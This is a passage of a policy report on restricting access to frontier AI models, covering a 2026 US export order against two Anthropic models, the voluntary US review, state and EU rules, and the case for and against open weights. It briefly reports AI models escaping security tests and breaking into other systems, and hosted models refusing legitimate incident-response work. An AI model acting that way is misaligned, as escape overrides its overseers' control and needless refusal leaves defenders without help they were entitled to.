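| Hacking | Cloud companies, web hosts and sellers of web addresses | Thousands of companies | Attackers can move there, though police may still seize servers |
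| Disinformation | Social media platforms, plus editors | A few platforms for most of the online audience, but thousands of newsrooms | The operation keeps the audience it has there |

DNA suppliers are few enough for governments to inspect, but nearly all of them have to take part, because a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% could therefore matter more than raising it from zero to 80%, at least against such a buyer.

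Near-full cooperation among web hosts is unrealistic. An attacker can rent from one of thousands of hosts, steal an account or use other people's infected computers. Pressure on hosts raises attackers' costs and gives the organisations under attack more time, but those organisations still have to patch their own systems.

Partial cooperation helps most against disinformation. If the three or four largest platforms remove an operation, it loses most of its potential audience on social media, even if every smaller site lets it stay. But the operation can still spread its story if it persuades a single newspaper to print it, because the newspaper's readers will share it.

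## What have governments done to control access?

By late 2026, most government rules on frontier models required developers to assess and disclose risks but let them decide whether to release a model. The United States went further in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models, and customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The American programme for reviewing new models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models.

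### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from the two models it had released three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

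According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had found. Bove reported that the administration feared hostile actors could use such a method to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. It also argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. Two days before the order, it had asked Congress to create such a power.

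The ban was also poorly suited to the stated risk. Export controls exist to keep things from foreigners, and this order did not bar Americans, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

Some observers suspected a political motive behind the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its model as dangerous. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was also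 asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests the concern went beyond one company.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which according to Bove comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

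Anthropic published four commitments. It will give government testers early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. These promises partly extended existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with American testers for nearly two years. The company also trained the stricter filter described earlier, so the government obtained a change to the product as well as promises.

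### Is using a hosted model an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under American law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country.

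It is less clear that this covers a hosted model, because the weights never leave the provider's computers. Years before the order, the Commerce Department advised cloud companies that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export of software. On that reasoning, a provider that lets a foreigner use Fable 5 is supplying a service and has not exported the model.

The government could reply that the service gives users what the controls are meant to withhold, since a foreign hacker who can get a model to write an exploit has little need for its weights. It could also argue that some answers could contain technical information that already requires a licence. But this second argument would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on every use of the model, including help with a school essay.

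Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned its clients that such controls could also cover indirect use. A foreign engineer might use a programming tool that calls Fable 5, and the employer might not know which model the tool calls. Companies would therefore have to identify every product that sends requests to a controlled model and everyone who uses those products. Anthropic complied with the order. The government then withdrew it without settling how far its powers extend, and another administration could try the same approach.

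Export law has an even larger gap for open-weight models, because it generally doesn't control published technology and software. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. The government can therefore stop a hosted model within hours, as it did in June, but has no comparable control over a model that people have already downloaded.

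### The voluntary American review

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed a gentler executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary review with AI developers. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

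The executive order bases the threshold on hacking alone, so a model that is unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The 30 days come before the partners get the model. The order does not specify how long the partners then have before the public gets it, although most of the repair work would happen in that period. In the earlier patching example, a large organisation needed 73 days to finish repairing a flaw after it was discovered.

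The order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. It told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are the least likely to get into a company's own access programme.

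The same section of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models, but this did not prevent the June ban, which relied on export controls. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, therefore calls the review "voluntary in name only" in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), since companies deciding whether to take part know what the government did to Anthropic.

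The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three anonymous people familiar with the policy, who said its central exemption would cover open-source and open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. The difference matters little in practice, since a Chinese developer has few reasons to submit a model to a voluntary American review.

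If the reports are right, an American company could avoid the review of a model by publishing its weights. MacCarthy's example is Meta, which planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During security testing, the closed version 1.1 had reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Exempting the newer version would remove the review from the one kind of release that the developer can't reverse. It would also limit what the review can achieve against hacking, because open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in that area within months.

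Outsiders can't check the current terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to which companies take part or what happens when a model fails.

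People have also questioned the independence of the testers. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a role in the review. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move from the Commerce Department to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried a similar account in November. A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems, but officials who answer to the White House may find it harder to report results it doesn't want.

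### Bills in Congress

A law could give the review published terms and a secure legal basis. In June, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the testing centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* says it would apply to developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

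The draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI but not how developers build it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety. But he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a stronger draft bill that senators were working on in September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

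Anthropic's own proposals changed over the same months. In June, it called for mandatory independent tests and for the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported. The dangers it listed included biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by proving in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

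Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Requiring the government to go to court would prevent another unexplained order like the one in June. But if the government had to show that harm was imminent, it might fail to stop a model that clearly helped with weapons when it couldn't point to anyone about to use it. A ruling against an open-weights model would do little good unless the government won it before the release.

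### California, New York and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules for frontier developers have much in common. They commonly require a company to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it and assess its models' risks. Most of these rules affect access indirectly, by making a company study the danger before it decides who may use a model.

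California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

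The law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information available in much the same form from another public source, which is close to a test of marginal risk. For hacking, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. People chose the targets and approved important steps in the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, so those intrusions might fall outside this part of the definition however much the model helped.

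New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an office to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would also have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure instead.

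The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market.

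A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if a model exceeds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

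| Measure | Main misuse risks covered | Can the government stop a release? | Open-weight models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voluntary review | Hacking | Not through the review itself | Reportedly exempt | Finished in August, terms unpublished |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, attacks by largely unsupervised AI | No | Covered | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No | Covered | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
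| EU AI Act and code | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | Yes | Covered above the threshold | Enforceable for new models |

The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. It can withdraw a model, but this would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission would also have trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no business in Europe.

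### Would a licence to publish weights violate free speech?

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish model weights would face a constitutional challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means making people get permission before they speak. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting the code online.

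The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

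Weights are a weaker case than source code because nobody can learn how to do anything by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading code. On this view, weights are more like a machine part than an essay. Supporters of open models can answer that researchers study weights, compare them and build on them, and that publishing weights is how a laboratory shares its results.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. Such a rule must serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A licence for the few models that have been shown to help people make weapons would be easier to defend than one for every large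 model. The government would also have to explain what the licence achieves if equally capable weights are already available from abroad.

A licence based on persuasive ability would be hardest to defend, because the First Amendment gives political argument its strongest protection. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on First Amendment grounds.

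### China's draft export rules

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese rules could affect these models more than American rules do. On 16 October 2026, China issued draft export rules for 23 AI technologies. The draft has provisions on malicious code and vulnerability discovery, and would require registration before some transfers. It exempts online services.

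That exemption would let a Chinese company keep offering hosted models to foreign customers, whereas the American order in June restricted an online service. The effect on misuse would depend on whether publishing weights counted as a transfer. If it did, a developer such as Moonshot AI might have to register before releasing a model that was good at hacking, and officials would have a chance to object. Otherwise, the rules would mainly affect private sales and licensing deals, and anyone could still download the models.

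Registration is a lighter requirement than a licence, because a government can learn of a transfer without having to approve it. China has also used export rules for purposes other than safety. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. A rule that keeps valuable technology at home might slow the spread of hacking skills, but it might equally cover commercially valuable models and miss dangerous ones.

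### Weapons treaties and talks with China

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban these weapons no matter how people design them. The chemical treaty covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. A new molecule proposed by AI would therefore be illegal as a weapon even if the treaty does not list it. International inspectors check declared chemical plants, but the biological treaty has no inspectorate.

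Both treaties require governments to stop people within their territory from making these weapons. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials and technology. Governments could cite these duties when they regulate DNA suppliers or dangerous biological tools. But neither the treaties nor the resolution sets a standard for AI models or defines when releasing one is reckless.

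Hacking tools have no equivalent ban, partly because defenders use them too. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, put software for secretly breaking into computers on its control list. Security researchers protested that the wording could make them apply for a licence before warning a foreign company about a flaw. In 2017, the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. China, the most important country for open-weight models, does not belong to the group, so even a well-written rule on AI models would not cover it.

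Direct talks with China could fill part of that gap. MacCarthy wrote in August that the two governments were due to begin discussing AI safety in September. He suggested starting with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI, because these would harm both countries. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse material. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

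The nuclear statement required little of either side, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. China would have to give up more under an agreement to hold back powerful open-weight models, because its companies use them to win customers abroad. MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain leverage by requiring safety reviews for any model sold there, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage. The two governments would also need to agree on tests and act on the results before a model's release. In Kimi K3's case, they would have had 11 days.

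## Do access restrictions do more good than harm?

Access restrictions do good when they delay attackers more than defenders and when defenders use the extra time. Nobody has measured these delays well, so much of the debate rests on judgement. Most participants want something between a permanent ban and unrestricted release.

### The case for restriction

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't withdraw published weights. Waiting to release a model that turns out to be harmless deprives the public of some months of use, whereas the danger from publishing a harmful one lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, also describes release as irreversible and proposes doing it in stages.

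Supporters of restriction add that a rare catastrophe can outweigh everyday benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits but adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would cost $10 trillion:

*expected yearly loss = 0.2% × $10 trillion = $20 billion*

The expected loss is twice the benefit. If the model adds only 0.05 percentage points, the expected loss falls to $5 billion and the benefit of publishing is larger. No existing study could distinguish between these two cases. The large laboratory trial of novices couldn't even distinguish a doubling of their success from no effect.

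Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hold one of the strongest versions of this view. As Toner describes their proposal, governments and companies would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and add safeguards, so that malicious people never get access. But Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare.

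### The case for openness

Restrictions can shut out defenders when they are responding to an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a security test broke into Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, according to Commey, and finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

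Trusted access could solve part of this problem. Anthropic's lowest tier for vetted security work now covers investigating attacks, but Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, so a company would need to apply before an attack. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house.

Researchers would lose access too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because outsiders can study and modify open-weight models much more freely than closed ones.

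Poorer countries have fewer alternatives to downloadable models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading a small model may be the only way to adapt AI to local needs without sending data abroad. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these countries would probably use Chinese models. In July, President Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and promised to help developing countries use it, according to the Atlantic Council.

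In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) fears that these Chinese models would be less safe. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. But no published safeguard yet holds against a skilled attacker who has the weights, so the government might have to pay for protection that nobody can deliver.

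Supporters of openness also worry that if a few companies control the best models, those companies can set prices, refuse customers and influence the rules that apply to their competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power. But in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said open models only partly help, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Publishing a model of that size gives more choice to companies, governments and well-funded universities, but not directly to someone with a laptop.

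### The case for adaptation

A third group thinks restrictions can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling AI's development and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner argues that a permanent restriction gets harder to enforce over time, because any fixed level of ability soon gets cheaper to match. A government can watch the few companies able to build the best model, but it can't keep watching everyone who could build one as good as last year's. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Soil contains traces of uranium, so the authorities would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

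Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a restriction relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by improving DNA screening and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their systems. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

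Kapoor and Narayanan point out that powerful programs for finding software flaws have been free for years and became core tools for defenders. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the AI agents of autumn 2026 not only found flaws but also carried out much of the intrusion.

Resilience also needs many agencies, companies and legislators to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been bad at this. Restricting one company is tempting because it is much easier. Toner concedes that the adaptation window may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Her suggestions for biology include broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, which scientists are unlikely to finish in a few months.

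Toner therefore supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run. They disagree mainly with people who want to block a capability's spread indefinitely.

### Who gets delayed?

Commey's model helps show when delaying access is useful. It divides people into skilled attackers, who can look for a substitute if a developer withholds an AI model; opportunists, who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get; and defenders. Skilled attackers could get a substitute through theft, distillation, resold accounts or another developer's release.

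The main variable is the rate at which each group finds a substitute. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.5 means two years. The model also includes how useful the capability is to each group. If a developer publishes the weights immediately, the expected gain for a group by a given date is:

*gain = usefulness × e^(−rate × years)*

The last part of the formula is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute on that date. Over a period of one year, with usefulness set at 1, the gain is e⁻², or about 0.14, for skilled attackers with a rate of 2 and e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for defenders with a rate of 0.5. Publishing adds more than four times as much for defenders, because most of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway.

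Commey's other examples show how easily the comparison can reverse:

| Illustrative case | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Attackers' gain from release | Defenders' gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have better alternatives | 6 months | 2 years | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Same waits, but the model is five times as useful to attackers | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |
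| Defenders have better alternatives | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Commey's main result is that restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders, on average, if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, restriction can be a better choice than release if opportunists would do a lot of damage, because they have almost no other way to get the capability and a release would give them nearly all of it.

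By the same reasoning, one developer's restraint is most useful when nobody else is about to release a comparable model. The rates for different routes add up, and withholding a model closes only one route. If rivals' releases alone give skilled attackers substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, about 86% of those attackers will have one within a year even if this developer withholds its model. In that case, restraint has to prevent enough opportunistic misuse to justify what defenders lose.

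Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, and giving selected defenders early access before publishing was best in 31%. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18%, and publishing with few safeguards was best in 7%.

These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Developer control won in 32% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8% with a narrower range. It won in 2.5% of cases where the expected damage from opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% where it was in the highest quarter.

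Nobody has good estimates of the model's inputs. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between releases, but not how long a particular criminal group or hospital takes to get an AI model working. Researchers also haven't measured how many people could carry out attacks only if an AI model were released publicly.

### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risk instead of reducing it. People who lose access to a monitored service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own machines, where nobody can see what they are doing.

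The evidence for this is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not that the controls failed overall, and it involved chips rather than AI models. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those employees were breaking an office rule, probably for convenience, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a terrorist would do. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, but publishing weights was legal throughout that period, so a ban can't have caused it.

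A stronger test would compare what people did before and after a restriction on a model. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 might allow such a comparison if hosting companies published their usage records for those weeks. Hugging Face's own investigation is a clear case of displacement, since its staff switched from a monitored model to an unmonitored one because of a refusal, but they were defenders. The attackers of autumn 2026 used open-weight models and resold accounts, which fits Gomes's argument, though they may have chosen these options because they were cheap.

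The claim is therefore plausible but weakly supported, and it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gomes expects less displacement if governments offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. He would prefer checks built into the chips, but acknowledges that existing chips without them would stay in use for years.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

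In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued against prohibition. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They added that open weights strengthen competition and let outsiders find and fix a model's weaknesses.

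Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei replied in a statement the company published that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

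Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. His main example was biology, where he feared an attacker could act quickly while a defence would take years. He also said that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

Everyone in this exchange had money at stake:

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Organised the letter | Sells chips, so it gains when more organisations run their own models |
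| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers that can run open-weight models |
| Meta | Signed | Benefits when other companies build on the models it publishes |
| OpenAI | Signed after a few days | Earns money from closed models but has also published open weights |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models that compete with free ones |

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after news coverage focused on their absence. Two days before the letter, Axios had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that safety rules could protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been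 his goal.

A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but Commey points out that commercial incentives can distort decisions both to restrict models and to release them. A company with a closed model earns subscription revenue whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, and one that publishes weights may win customers or undercut a rival while other people are harmed by misuse.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

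MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to ban any model that fails a safety assessment. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only honest companies, since criminals could still download the model. MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun laws, but that governments enforce those laws and public safety improves as a result.

He also doubts that criminals would find a banned model so easily. They would need to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on computers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law.

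GitHub's removal of ARTEX didn't stop it from spreading. But ARTEX is easy to copy and run, whereas few people own the chips needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A ban on hosting would therefore work best against the largest models, at least until someone fits the same ability into a smaller one. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

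MacCarthy thinks the real gap in access restrictions is that they don't reach companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and that cooperation with China could narrow it. But China has not settled its own policy. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's July speech called for openness but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because it would be in China's interest too.

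### Disagreements about facts and values

Research could settle part of this dispute. Amodei and the companies that signed the letter disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction buys a few months at most, while people who want to delay open releases by a year or two must believe a longer delay is possible. Better trials, and better records of how quickly people obtain and use new models, would bring these estimates closer together.

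Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. An epidemic would harm people around the world who had no say in a model's release. But restrictions mostly affect honest users, and Kapoor and Narayanan object to limiting the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm. Someone who cares most about preventing the worst outcome may accept those limits, while someone who distrusts both governments and large AI companies may prefer a somewhat higher risk to giving them more control.

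People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions on open development should require evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2025, when it strengthened Claude Opus 4's safeguards because it couldn't rule out danger.

The tests that Amodei and MacCarthy want would not settle these disagreements. A test can estimate how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but somebody still has to decide how much help to allow.
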